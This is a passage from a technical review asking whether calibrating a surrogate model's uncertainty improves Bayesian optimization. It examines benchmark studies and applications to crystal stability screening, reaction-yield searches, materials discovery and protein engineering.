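One illustration uses the Forrester function, a curve with one input, a shallow dip near 0.2 and a much deeper one near 0.8. Two searches, one with a standard surrogate and one with a recalibrated surrogate, used an upper confidence bound and started from the same three points, none in the deep dip. The standard surrogate was nearly flat between 0.6 and 0.9, with narrow uncertainty ranges, so its search never sampled there and stayed in the shallow dip. By step 12, the recalibrated search had detected that its ranges were too narrow. It widened them, sampled the unexplored region and found the lowest point. In some repetitions, a starting point fell close to the lowest point, and the two searches did about equally well.

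### What the theorems leave open

Deshpande and Kuleshov also give theorems about expected loss. If *g* is some function of the result, such as the loss from a decision, the main one states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}[g(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}[g(y)]$$

The left side is the true average of *g*, and the right side is the average that the model *Q* predicts. According to the theorem, the two are equal whenever the model's quantiles are calibrated, *g* is never negative, and *g* always rises or always falls with *y*.

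As stated, this is false. Suppose experiments are split equally between two types. The model predicts a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 for type 1 and from 0 to 20 for type 2, but the true results are uniform from 0 to 1 for type 1 and from 10 to 20 for type 2. Overall, results fall below the model's *p*-quantile in exactly a share *p* of cases, because type 1 results fill the lower half of their predicted range and type 2 results fill the upper half of theirs. But the model's average prediction is 5.5, and the average result is 7.75. The proof relies on the stronger condition that, for any fixed cut-off, results exceed it in 30% of the cases where the model gives a 30% chance of that, and likewise for every other probability.

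A second theorem limits how often the loss can far exceed the model's expected loss. The loss is at least *t* times the model's expected loss in at most 1/*t* of cases, so it is at least double in at most half of them.

Neither theorem is about search speed. Both average over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, but a search picks the candidate with the highest score, which favours candidates whose scores are too high. Even the useless forecaster from the first section, which gives every candidate the same long-run range, satisfies both theorems. The 2023 version nevertheless argues that it is "much better to be calibrated than sharp". The 2024 successor, *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, makes the more defensible claim that calibration is preferable among models with the same proper score.

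### The first benchmark results

Deshpande and Kuleshov ran each comparison five times. The table shows the lowest value found on each of three functions, averaged over those runs. Output warping is a rival method that transforms the measured values before fitting the surrogate.

| Function | Lowest possible | Standard | Recalibrated | Output warping | Runs in which recalibrated beat standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
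| Forrester (1 input) | −6.02 | −0.99 | −4.98 | −6.02 | 4 of 5 |
| Ackley (2 inputs) | 0 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Alpine (10 inputs) | 0 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 3 of 5 |

On the Forrester function, every standard search ended in the shallow dip. With recalibration, the average result was roughly what four successful searches and one failed search would give. Searches with output warping found the lowest point every time, so a surrogate that fitted the curve better removed the problem without recalibration.

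With only five runs, the recalibrated method would win at least four 19% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. On seven other functions, recalibration won 23 of 35 runs. It reduced the area under the search's progress curve, a measure of speed, on four of the seven functions and increased it on three, with changes ranging from 16% better to 12% worse.

Those seven comparisons are hard to interpret because they all used probability of improvement. If $F_x(f^*)$ is the predicted probability that candidate *x* will beat the record, recalibration changes it to $R(F_x(f^*))$. Since *R* is increasing, this does not change the candidates' ranking, and the search should make the same choices (apart from ties). The differences must therefore come from how the software adjusts individual standard deviations, or from chance.

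Recalibration helped on some hyperparameter tuning tasks. For an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the recalibrated search had a lower average error after 50 trials and needed about half as many trials to get there. Recalibration did not help on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Deshpande and Kuleshov also report that the benefit shrank gradually as the number of inputs grew.

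### A thousand searches per surrogate

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They used ten test functions for each number of inputs from one to ten and searched each function from ten random starts, for a total of 1,000 searches per surrogate. Each search had 10 random trials followed by 90 chosen by expected improvement, all with some measurement noise.

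They compared Gaussian processes, deep ensembles, random forests and Bayesian neural networks as surrogates. A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty. A random forest uses the disagreement among decision trees in the same way, and a Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution on each of its weights. To measure calibration error, they compared the stated and observed shares of outcomes at 20 probability levels, using 1,000 random points, and averaged the squared gaps.

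With all surrogates pooled, searches with worse calibration tended to end with higher regret. The correlation was 0.28 when the surrogate had learned from 100 random points and 0.16 when it had learned from the points the search collected. But the link mostly disappeared within each type of surrogate. The two correlations were both 0.02 for Gaussian processes, 0.07 and 0.02 for deep ensembles, and −0.23 and −0.32 for Bayesian neural networks.

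This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. The Bayesian neural networks had by far the worst average calibration error after the search (0.119, against 0.017 to 0.039 for the others) and final regret (0.56, against 0.001 to 0.03 for the others and 0.30 for random search). Their points are high on both measures and the other surrogates' points are low on both, so a line fitted to all the points slopes upwards even though there is no upward slope within either cluster. A surrogate that predicts badly will often be both miscalibrated and useless for searching, so poor prediction can explain the pooled correlation even if calibration has no effect of its own.

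In the version published later in 2023 under the same title, Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues ran 2,560 searches for each pairing of a surrogate with an acquisition rule. The overall correlation between calibration error and total regret was again 0.28 on test functions, and 0.42 on tuning tasks. After controlling for the type of surrogate, the correlation was −0.06 on test functions, which could easily be chance, and −0.24 on tuning tasks.

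The lack of correlation is fairly weak evidence by itself. Searches with the same surrogate may differ little in calibration, and some functions are much harder than others, which could hide a modest effect. Deliberately changing the calibration and measuring the effect on regret is more informative.

### Changing the calibration on purpose

Both versions of the study tested the leave-one-out method. The table shows average calibration error and total regret before and after recalibration for the two best surrogates. (Regret is in standard deviations of each function's values, so it isn't comparable between rows for different tests.)

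| Test | Surrogate | Calibration error | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 test functions, 10 starts each | Gaussian process | 0.017 → 0.012 | 6.8 → 8.9 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.024 → 0.017 | 10.7 → 12.4 |
| One digit-recognition tuning task, 10 starts | Gaussian process | 0.019 → 0.041 | 8.0 → 6.9 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.052 → 0.064 | 7.2 → 6.8 |
| Six tuning tasks, 100 starts each, three acquisition rules | Gaussian process | 0.014 → 0.015 | 1.60 → 1.84 |
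| | Deep ensemble | 0.037 → 0.042 | 0.95 → 1.15 |

On the test functions, recalibration reduced the calibration error of both surrogates by about 30%, but total regret rose by 31% for Gaussian processes and 16% for deep ensembles. Each increase is about two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent, so recalibration may not have done real harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Final regret was nearly unchanged for Gaussian processes (0.0013 before recalibration and 0.0012 after) and rose from 0.0022 to 0.0038 for deep ensembles.

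On the tuning tasks, recalibration worsened the calibration of both surrogates. These results are evidence against the leave-one-out method, but they can't show whether better calibration would have helped. On the digit-recognition task, regret fell while calibration got worse, but Foldager and colleagues don't rule out chance because they used ten starts.

The last two rows also show that average calibration is a poor guide to which surrogate to use. Before recalibration, the deep ensemble's calibration error was more than twice that of the Gaussian process, but its total regret was 41% lower.

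In a separate test in the published version, Foldager and colleagues multiplied every predicted standard deviation by a constant *c*, from 0.0001 to 100. They used the six tuning tasks, with expected improvement and 40 starts each. Every surrogate had its lowest calibration error at some *c* above 1, so all of them were somewhat overconfident to begin with. But the *c* that gave the best calibration did not give the lowest regret. As *c* increased above 1, regret rose quickly for every surrogate except the larger of two Bayesian neural networks, though for Gaussian processes it first fell slightly. Values below 1 did less harm and even seemed to help random forests.

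Underconfidence therefore worsened results more than overconfidence did in these tests. But changing *c* also changes how much expected improvement explores, so the result may only mean that less exploration worked better on these tasks. In the preprint's version of the test, regret stayed fairly stable until the calibration error passed about 0.08, then rose rapidly. That threshold is nearly five times the average calibration error of an unaltered Gaussian process on the test functions.

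### Starting points and surrogates

Deshpande and Kuleshov started many of their searches from three random points, while Foldager and colleagues always started from ten. Deshpande and Kuleshov's sensitivity tests on the Forrester function suggest that the number of starting points matters. Recalibration improved their speed measure by 19% with three points, 9% with four and 2% with seven, and made it 1% worse with ten. With four points, the advantage also depended on chance gaps between them. It disappeared when the program spread the points with a Sobol sequence, which covers the range evenly, and recalibration was 8% worse with a Latin hypercube, another spacing method.

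This fits the Forrester run, where the standard search failed because no starting point fell in the deep dip. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) also used three random starting points, and it too reports that recalibration found lower minima, or the same ones in fewer steps. But ten points cover a curve with one input far better than a space with ten inputs, and Foldager and colleagues found no general benefit across functions with one to ten inputs. Having few starting points can explain some of the early gains, but not why the later tests found no gains on functions with many inputs.

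The benefit of recalibration also depends on the surrogate, since a badly wrong one leaves more to correct. When Deshpande and Kuleshov gave the Gaussian process a linear kernel, which can represent only straight lines, the standard search got the worst possible speed score of 1.00 on the Forrester function and the recalibrated one got 0.52. With three kernels that allow curves, recalibration improved the score by about a fifth.

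However, recalibration can't make a surrogate useful if its predictions carry hardly any information. In the preprint, it reduced the Bayesian neural networks' calibration error from 0.119 to 0.078, but their final regret was 0.56 before and 0.59 after, about twice that of random search.

### A correction based on a few results

Foldager and colleagues' own explanation is that a search collects too few results to measure calibration. If a model is perfect, the observed share of results below its *p*-quantile still varies by chance, with variance

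$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

for *N* independent results. With ten results, the share below the model's median has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The expected calibration error of this perfect model, averaged over 20 levels, is about 0.016, which is almost the same as the 0.017 that the real Gaussian process had on a large test set. A program that recalibrates on ten results can't tell the two apart, and may correct a good model in the wrong direction. Results from a search are also not independent, which generally makes matters worse.

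This explains why recalibration failed to improve calibration on the tuning tasks. It doesn't explain the test functions, where calibration improved but regret did not, or Deshpande and Kuleshov's gains, which came with even fewer results to calibrate on. In the Forrester run, recalibration only required detecting that the ranges were much too narrow, and a rough estimate may be enough for that.

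### The acquisition rule

Doyle (2025), in *Enhancing Performance and Calibration in Quantile Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that the effect of recalibration depends on the rule that uses the probabilities to choose the next trial. His surrogates predict several quantiles of each result without assuming a normal distribution. A conformal correction then widens or narrows the predicted ranges according to how far held-out results fell outside or inside them. He tested the correction on five large neural-network tuning tasks, with 20 random starts and 100 trials per search. The first 15 trials were random, and the correction began once there were 32 results.

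The correction improved calibration. It also produced a large, statistically significant gain in search performance under expected improvement, though the gain was smaller with a Gaussian process surrogate than with one built from decision trees. Under Thompson sampling, the effect on search performance ranged from insignificant to slightly harmful.

Doyle suggests that better calibration can hurt when a model's errors happen to suit the task. A surrogate that understates its uncertainty will do better than a calibrated one on a task that rewards greedy search, and one that overstates it will do better on a task that rewards exploration. Foldager and colleagues' random forests, which seemed to benefit from artificially reduced uncertainty, may be an example.

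Another explanation is that the correction may seldom change which candidate Thompson sampling chooses. In this version, the program draws one of the predicted quantiles at random for each of 2,000 candidates and tests the candidate with the highest draw. With four quantiles, about 500 candidates draw their highest one, and the winner is usually among them. In its simplest form, the correction adds the same amount to every candidate's highest quantile, which leaves their order unchanged. The same addition can change the order under expected improvement, because it moves more of the prediction past the record for some candidates than for others.

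The acquisition rule alone can't explain the disagreement, because the preprint by Foldager and colleagues used expected improvement throughout and found no benefit from recalibration. Their published results for recalibration average over three rules, which could hide a gain under one of them. Doyle also reports average ranks, which don't show how many trials recalibration saves. With decision trees as the surrogate, expected improvement ranked well below Thompson sampling even after recalibration, so changing the rule helped more than recalibrating did.

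### Calibrating only the results that could beat the record

Expected improvement uses only the part of each prediction that beats the best result so far, and errors there barely affect most calibration measures. Suppose lower results are better, and results fall below a model's 1% quantile 4% of the time, four times as often as the model predicts. Even if 1% is one of the 20 levels in Foldager and colleagues' measure, this adds only $0.03^2/20$, or 0.000045, to the calibration error. A correction could therefore reduce the average error considerably without fixing the probabilities used to choose the next trial.

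Pion and Vazquez (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization*, therefore calibrate only the low end of the predictions. There are by definition no results below the current record to calibrate on, so they use a slightly higher threshold *t*, typically the value that separates the lowest 5% of results from the rest. They keep the Gaussian process's mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ and replace the normal distribution with a more flexible one:

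$$F(z\mid x) = \Theta_b\!\left(\frac{z-\mu(x)}{\lambda\,\sigma(x)}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the width and *b* sets the shape of the tails. The distribution is normal when $b = 2$ and has heavier tails when *b* is smaller. After each trial, the program chooses $\lambda$ and *b* to meet two conditions as nearly as possible. The first is that the model gets the total amount of promising space right, which means that the ratio

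$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average predicted probability of a result below } t}{\text{share of the search space where the result is below } t}$$

should equal 1. If 2% of the space lies below the threshold and the model's average probability is 0.5%, then $\kappa$ is 0.25 and the model makes promising regions look four times rarer than they are. The second condition is that, among the results below *t*, the model correctly predicts how far below they fall.

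Like Deshpande and Kuleshov, they estimate both from leave-one-out predictions. But a search collects most of its results near places that already looked good, so they give less weight to results from crowded regions so that the weighted results represent the whole space.

They ran 100 searches per function, each starting from ten random points per input and using expected improvement. They measured success by the share of the search space that is better than the best point found. If that share is one in a million, a random trial has a one-in-a-million chance of beating that point.

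Calibrating the low end of the prediction improved on the standard Gaussian process on all four functions in the main comparison. Recalibrating the whole prediction did not consistently help, which agrees with Foldager and colleagues. The online method from the 2024 successor to Deshpande and Kuleshov's work performed about the same as no recalibration, except on the Ackley function. Every search began with at least 20 points, so the gains from low-end calibration can't be due to a tiny starting set.

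Pion and Vazquez also tested the two conditions separately on two functions. On the Goldstein–Price function, each condition alone helped, but getting the amount of promising space right helped more. On the four-input Ackley function, searches that met only one condition did no better overall than the standard model, while those that met both did clearly better. A search that corrected only the shape of the low end progressed more slowly there because it could still misjudge how much of the space was promising.

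The method may work largely by adjusting exploration. When $b = 2$, it multiplies every uncertainty by the same constant, as in Foldager and colleagues' test, but the program resets the constant after each trial. Under an upper confidence bound, this is the same as changing the weight on uncertainty. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) similarly reports that a calibrated confidence bound explored the Ackley and Rosenbrock functions more exhaustively than the usual one. A fair test of calibration would therefore include a search that tunes its exploration weight in some other way. The 2024 successor includes such a search, a confidence-bound method that adapts as it runs, and reports that the calibrated search did better.

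Better prediction can also help optimization more than better calibration does. Petit, Bect and Vazquez (2025), in *Relaxed Gaussian Process Interpolation*, let the surrogate's predictions differ from poor observed results, as long as those predictions stay on the poor side of a threshold. The model can then fit the promising region more closely. In Pion and Vazquez's comparison, this method beat low-end calibration on the three smoother functions and lost to it on Ackley. It took about ten times as long to fit, which is unimportant if each trial takes days.

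Low-end calibration made little difference on functions that the standard Gaussian process already handled well, such as the Michalewicz and Shekel functions. Pion and Vazquez prove that the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space if the Gaussian process's settings stay fixed, but they don't show how quickly. All their tests used exact measurements, and most had few inputs. With noisy measurements, a laboratory can't see which results truly lie below the threshold, so researchers would have to redefine both conditions before using the method there.

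## What has calibration added in chemistry, materials and biology?

Studies of chemical reactions and materials report larger savings than the tests on mathematical functions, sometimes more than 40% of the experiments. Several attribute these savings to better uncertainty estimates, but most of the studies replaced the whole surrogate model, which changes the average predictions as well as the uncertainty. CrystalJev, Kang and colleagues' work on hypothetical crystals, is more informative because some of its comparisons change only the probabilities and others change only the rule that uses them.

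### How CrystalJev estimates stability

Researchers count a crystal as stable if no mixture of known materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The standard way to check this is density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. An interatomic potential, a neural network trained on millions of these calculations, is faster. One pass through the network estimates the energy with the atoms in their current positions. A relaxation, which moves the atoms to their lowest-energy positions, takes about 30 passes. A DFT calculation takes orders of magnitude more computation than one pass.

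Screening programmes usually relax every candidate, but CrystalJev first runs the potential once on the unrelaxed crystal. It feeds the potential's internal description of the atoms, along with ten physical quantities such as forces and stresses, to decision trees trained on crystals of known stability. Platt scaling, fitted to a random 5% of the candidates, then calibrates the output. The test data came from a public benchmark of 215,488 crystals, 15.5% of them stable according to DFT. The trees' training data included none of the combinations of elements in the test set.

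With MACE-MP-0, one of two older potentials, the single pass had a better logarithmic score than a full relaxation (0.191 against 0.247, where lower is better) and used a thirtieth of the computation. Both sets of probabilities were calibrated on the same crystals, so the improvement was mostly in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.951 for the single pass against 0.913 for relaxation. With five newer potentials, whose relaxations are far more accurate, the single pass scored 7–42% worse than relaxation.

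In another comparison, recalibration alone closed about two-fifths of the gap between two models. The more conventional one predicted a range for each crystal's energy and converted it into a probability of stability. Using the same information from MACE-MP-0, it scored 0.223, which recalibration improved to 0.211. Trees trained directly on whether a crystal was stable scored 0.192, so closing the rest of the gap required a better model.

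### Changing only the cut-off

The cleanest test of calibration in the study uses the published energy predictions of 65 models unchanged. The standard rule attempts every crystal whose predicted energy is at or below that of the competing known materials. Kang and colleagues instead fitted a curve that converts predicted energy into a probability of stability, then attempted every crystal whose probability was at least the attempt cost *c*. The probability never rises as predicted energy increases, so the two rules differ only in the highest predicted energy they accept.

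A crystal predicted to lie exactly at the cut-off might seem to have a 50% chance of being stable, but the chance is usually lower. In this benchmark, there are 1.6 times as many crystals just above the cut-off as just below it, so prediction errors make more unstable crystals look stable than the reverse. Suppose the number of crystals near the cut-off grows with energy *E* as $e^{\kappa E}$, and a model's errors have average *b* and standard deviation *s*. A crystal with a predicted energy *t* above the cut-off is then stable with probability

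$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\kappa s^2-t}{s}\right)$$

The benchmark has a $\kappa$ of about 14.5 per electronvolt (eV), with energies measured per atom. For a model with no bias and a typical error of 0.03 eV, the probability at the usual cut-off is about one in three. The best cut-off for an attempt cost *c* is where the formula equals *c*. If an attempt costs 0.1 of a hit, the laboratory should accept crystals predicted to lie up to 0.025 eV above the usual cut-off. If it costs 0.7 of a hit, the laboratory should accept only crystals predicted to lie at least 0.029 eV below it. Across the 65 models, the formula's probabilities at the usual cut-off correlated at 0.96 with the measured ones.

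Kang and colleagues consider 0.7 of a hit's value a typical cost of trying to make a crystal. At that cost, calibration raised the net gain by a median of 12.8 hits per 1,000 candidates for 25 interatomic potentials trained on the Materials Project, a public database. A laboratory that knew exactly which crystals were stable would attempt only the 155 stable ones in each 1,000 and gain 0.3 from each, or 46.5 in total, so 12.8 is more than a quarter of the best possible result. For ten models that aren't interatomic potentials, the median improvement was 85.6, which exceeds 46.5 because under the standard rule their attempts had cost more than their hits were worth.

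The gain depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. It disappears when that cost matches the one implied by the standard cut-off, and the median implied cost for the 25 potentials is 0.33. The gain would also be zero for a laboratory that attempts a fixed number of crystals from the top of the list, since calibration doesn't change the order. A laboratory could get the same gain without probabilities by using a labelled sample to find the best energy cut-off for its own costs. But a calibrated curve works for every cost, and 200 random labels were enough to fit a nearly optimal one.

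### Choosing which crystals to relax

The order in which crystals were relaxed had a much larger effect in percentage terms. Kang and colleagues started from the calibrated single-pass probabilities and assumed that the laboratory could relax only some of the candidates before deciding which to attempt. Relaxing every candidate would give the full benefit, and the table shows how much of it each order recovered, averaged over seven potentials.

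| Order of relaxation | Cost 0.5, 10% relaxed | Cost 0.5, 20% relaxed | Cost 0.7, 10% relaxed | Cost 0.7, 20% relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable first | 1% | 77% | 17% | 88% |
| Random | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Probability closest to the attempt cost | 76% | 92% | 65% | 88% |
| Highest estimated value of information | 78% | 93% | 84% | 96% |

At a cost of 0.5 and a budget of 10%, relaxing crystals in order of probability, highest first, recovered at most 4% of the benefit for any of the seven potentials. This was less than choosing at random recovered, because the top tenth of the list consists mostly of crystals that the laboratory would attempt anyway. With a budget of 20%, the same order does fairly well because it also reaches the doubtful cases.

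Estimating the value of information has a clear advantage over choosing the crystals closest to the decision boundary only when an attempt costs much more or less than half the value of a hit. If an attempt costs 0.7 of a hit, crystals with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 are equally close to the boundary, but a perfect test is worth 0.18 of a hit for the first and 0.14 for the second. At a cost of 0.5, the estimate recovered 77% of the benefit using the probability alone and 78% when given more information about each crystal, including its forces, stresses and energies.

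These percentages are shares of a small gain. At a cost of 0.5, the single pass alone gained 38 to 57 net hits per 1,000 candidates, and relaxing every crystal added only 3.0 to 10.3 more, depending on the potential. Relaxing a tenth of the crystals therefore added roughly 2 to 8 net hits per 1,000 in the best order, and almost none when the most probable crystals were relaxed first.

All the orders used the same probabilities, so the differences between them come only from the rule. Calibration matters to the rule because a crystal with a stated probability of 0.5 is a doubtful case only if 0.5 is about right. But Kang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with uncalibrated probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the 78% depends on calibration.

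In one case, poor calibration distorted the estimated value of relaxing crystals. The probabilities before and after relaxation were first calibrated separately, and for one potential, CHGNet, those after relaxation were too low in two groups of promising crystals. They averaged 0.62 and 0.71, although 64% and 76% of the crystals were stable. As a result, relaxing these crystals appeared to have a negative value, which is impossible if the new probabilities equal the old ones on average. Recalibrating the probabilities after relaxation, with those from before it as an input, removed the problem.

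A laboratory can also estimate how useful relaxations will be, without labelling more crystals, by taking crystals with single-pass probabilities near 0.5 and measuring how widely their probabilities scatter after relaxation. If the probabilities barely change, relaxation adds little information. Kang and colleagues' formula for this estimate predicted the benefit of relaxing every crystal to within a factor of 1.4.

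### When a full calculation can follow

The best order in which to relax crystals changes if the laboratory can also run DFT on a crystal before attempting it. An order that ignores this option spends relaxations on crystals that DFT would settle anyway. With DFT costing a twentieth of the value of a hit, attempt costs of 0.3 to 0.7, and a tenth of the crystals relaxed, orders that ignored DFT recovered 19–28% of the benefit of relaxing every crystal, while an order that allowed for it recovered 43–52%.

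Looking ahead helped most for potentials whose relaxations are least informative. At an attempt cost of 0.5, it raised the recovered share from 1% to 44% for CHGNet, but only from 40% to 48% for eSEN-30M-OAM, one of the most accurate potentials.

A laboratory can also use the probabilities to decide which crystals need DFT. If each attempt subtracts 0.5 from the number of hits and each DFT calculation subtracts 0.05, the laboratory drops crystals with a probability below 0.1, attempts those above 0.9 without further checks, and runs DFT on the rest. With single-pass probabilities, this rule gained 58–66 net hits per 1,000 candidates, compared with 47–64 for the usual practice of running DFT on every crystal that relaxation predicts to be stable. Running DFT on every candidate gained only 27. The comparison with usual practice doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the model and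 the decision rule also differ.

### A test on new crystals

Kang and colleagues then generated 8,000 new candidates and recorded their predictions before running DFT on random samples. In the last sample, of 1,389 crystals, the calibrated single pass gained 28 more net hits per 1,000 than relaxation with the standard cut-off for MACE-MP-0, and 21 more for CHGNet, at an attempt cost of 0.7. (Only 5.8% of these crystals were stable, so even perfect knowledge would have gained about 17. Most of the improvement came from avoiding losses.)

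This comparison changes both the predictions and the cut-off, but a third rule helps separate their effects. It converted the standard rule's relaxed energies into calibrated probabilities, and its result was within 3 net hits per 1,000 of the single pass at this cost. Calibrating the relaxed predictions therefore accounts for a gain of at least 25 net hits per 1,000 for MACE-MP-0 and at least 18 for CHGNet.

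An earlier random sample shows that the gain was so large because the original cut-off admitted many unstable crystals. Only 49% of the crystals that MACE-MP-0 predicted to be stable were stable, and only 57% of those that CHGNet did. If each attempt deducts 0.7 of a hit, attempting all of them gives a negative number of net hits on average. Two newer potentials, MatterSim and ORB-v3, were right 83% and 90% of the time. For these, the single pass and the standard rule differed by at most 4 net hits per 1,000, mostly in favour of the standard rule.

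At low attempt costs, the single-pass first estimate could do worse than relaxation. With eSEN-30M-OAM and an attempt cost of 0.3, it gained 11 fewer net hits per 1,000 than calibrated relaxation. For four of the five potentials analysed, the benefit of relaxing was also smaller than the probabilities implied, though the difference was often small enough to be due to chance.

A hit here is also only a computed result. Of the 100 crystals that ORB-v3 ranked highest, 98 were stable compared with the materials in the benchmark's reference database. When Kang and colleagues added competing materials from a larger database, only 52 remained stable. Calibration can't correct for a reference database that omits the materials a crystal would decompose into.

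### Finding good reaction conditions

A language model can supply the input to a surrogate model without choosing experiments itself. *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) used one this way to search for high-yield Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join carbon and nitrogen atoms and are common in drug synthesis. The data covered 3,955 reactions for five products, with different starting materials, additives, bases and ligands. Each search began with ten low-yield reactions and picked 50 more, one at a time. The yields were already known, so the program looked them up.

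The search found 43% of the reactions in the top 5%, up from 24%. For an average product, that is about 17 of the 40 best reactions instead of 10. Choosing at random would find two or three.

The 24% baseline was not an uncalibrated model. It was a Gaussian process, which states its own uncertainty, and its inputs were descriptions of the reactions produced by a general-purpose language model called T5. T5 turned a written description of each reaction into a list of numbers, and those numbers stayed fixed throughout the search. In the new method, training adjusts T5 and the Gaussian process together after each result, by maximising

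$$\log p(\mathbf y) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf y^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf y-\tfrac12\log|K|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

Here **y** contains the *n* yields measured so far, relative to the model's overall average, and *K* contains the model's covariance for each pair of yields. The first term penalises a model whose predictions fit the measured yields poorly, and the second penalises one that spreads its probability over too wide a range of yields. To score well, the model has to place reactions with similar yields close together, which improves both its average predictions and its uncertainty estimates.

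The 19-point gain therefore can't be credited to calibration. A simpler change to the inputs produced most of it. When Ranković and Schwaller replaced T5's numbers with a standard chemical fingerprint, which records the structural changes in a reaction, the ordinary Gaussian process found 38% of the best reactions. The new method found about two more of the 40 best reactions per product than this stronger baseline did.

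Their analysis also suggests that the inputs matter. Across 14 fixed ways of describing the reactions, search performance had a correlation of 0.92 with a measure of how smoothly yields varied between neighbouring reactions. The accuracy of the model's average predictions was a weaker guide to search performance.

There is some evidence that uncertainty mattered too. Ranković and Schwaller compared their joint method with a two-stage one that first trains the language model only to predict results accurately and adds uncertainty afterwards. Over 19 chemical tasks, the joint method found more than twice as many of the best candidates. In 85% of tasks, the two-stage method with T5 did worse than leaving the language model unchanged. But the two-stage method also used a different kind of surrogate, so the comparison doesn't show that poor uncertainty caused its worse results.

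A later version, with 23 tasks, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026. According to EPFL's *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery*, 36.3% of the conditions the method tested were among the best 5%, compared with 29.7% for Bayesian optimization with descriptions designed by experts. In 50 experiments, that is about 18 such conditions instead of 15. The method matched the results of traditional methods with over 40% fewer experiments. Here too, the baseline differed in how it described each experiment.

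### A pretrained model for small materials datasets

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model Surrogates Enable Data-Efficient Active Learning for Materials Discovery*, credit calibration more directly. They used TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial prediction problems. Given a small table of results, it predicts a full distribution for each new candidate without further training. They compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes and random forests on ten materials datasets, including copper alloys, metallic glasses and electrolytes. Each search started with the worst-performing candidates and continued until it found the best one.

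On average, TabPFN needed 52% fewer evaluations than the Gaussian process and 30% fewer than the random forest, but these averages cover only the eight datasets, out of ten, on which TabPFN did best. If it had tied with both models on the other two, the averages over all ten would be about 42% and 24%.

The savings also exclude evaluations in the starting set, and TabPFN showed its full advantage only when that set contained about 10–20% of the candidates. Suppose a laboratory has already tested 50 of 500 candidates. If a Gaussian process then needs 40 more tests and TabPFN needs 19, TabPFN saves 52% of the additional tests but only 23% of the total. With a smaller starting set, the Gaussian process could do as well or better.

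To explain the savings, Hu and colleagues measured prediction quality on two of the datasets. TabPFN had the best logarithmic score, but that score improves with more accurate average predictions as well as with better calibration. TabPFN also had the lowest *sparsification error*, which measures whether removing the predictions with the highest stated uncertainty also removes the largest errors. This measure depends only on the ranking of the uncertainties, so a model could do well even if all its ranges were ten times too narrow.

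Other results from the same study make calibration a less likely explanation. Hu and colleagues introduced acquisition rules that rescale the predictions and uncertainties of all candidates to between 0 and 1, which discards the absolute size of the uncertainty. They also tried rules that combine TabPFN's average predictions with the Gaussian process's uncertainty. They report that these changes made TabPFN's searches even more efficient. If the absolute size of TabPFN's uncertainty had been the main source of its advantage, discarding or replacing it should have made the searches worse.

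The input features also mattered. A set of more than 120 chemical descriptors made searches slower for copper alloys and thermal conductivity but gave the best results for metallic glasses. TabPFN replaced the whole surrogate, so the average predictions changed along with the uncertainty. A more direct test would keep the average predictions fixed and correct only the uncertainty. Hu and colleagues describe the Gaussian process's ranges as too wide, so narrowing them and repeating its searches would show how much of the difference between the two models comes from the width of those ranges.

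### Proteins

In simulated Bayesian optimization of proteins, using uncertainty to choose which variant to test often failed to beat greedy choice, which always tests the variant with the best predicted result (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification for Protein Engineering* compared several ways of estimating the uncertainty of deep-learning predictions. It assessed their accuracy, calibration and the width of the predicted ranges, then simulated searches using existing measurements. No method was best across all datasets and measures. The methods can also differ in their average predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recalibrating a single model.

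### Unfamiliar materials

In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested recalibration without changing the average predictions. They aimed to make a model accurate on a new type of material with as few additional results as possible. For formation energy and band gap, they trained models on materials without fluorine, or without iron, and then trained them further on materials containing the missing element. For solubility, they held out a group of dissimilar molecules.

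The increase in error depended heavily on which element was left out of training. A neural network trained without fluorine to predict formation energy had an average error of 0.036 eV per atom on familiar materials and 1.091 on materials containing fluorine, about 30 times as large. For a network trained without iron, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.064.

The uncertainty of each prediction came from the disagreement among five separately trained networks, or among 500 slightly altered copies of one network. Dale and colleagues corrected it with either a linear adjustment or another neural network. Both corrections used errors on familiar materials, as a laboratory would have to before it had results for the new ones. The search then repeatedly added the materials with the highest uncertainty to the training data.

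Calibrating the uncertainty generally did not reduce the amount of data needed, compared with either leaving it uncalibrated or choosing at random. For unfamiliar materials, the uncertainty was often more accurate before calibration than after, because a calibration fitted to errors of about 0.04 eV contains no information about errors of 1 eV. The problem also appeared with random forests and boosted decision trees, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

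The linear adjustment was unlikely to help a search that always picks the material with the highest uncertainty, because it doesn't change the order of the uncertainties if its slope is positive. The neural-network correction can change the order, but it learned to do so from familiar materials. To help, a correction would have to identify which predictions for unfamiliar materials are least reliable. Dale and colleagues suggest looking for that information in the materials' input features, since disagreement among the models didn't always provide it.

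## Can language models choose experiments by their own stated probabilities?

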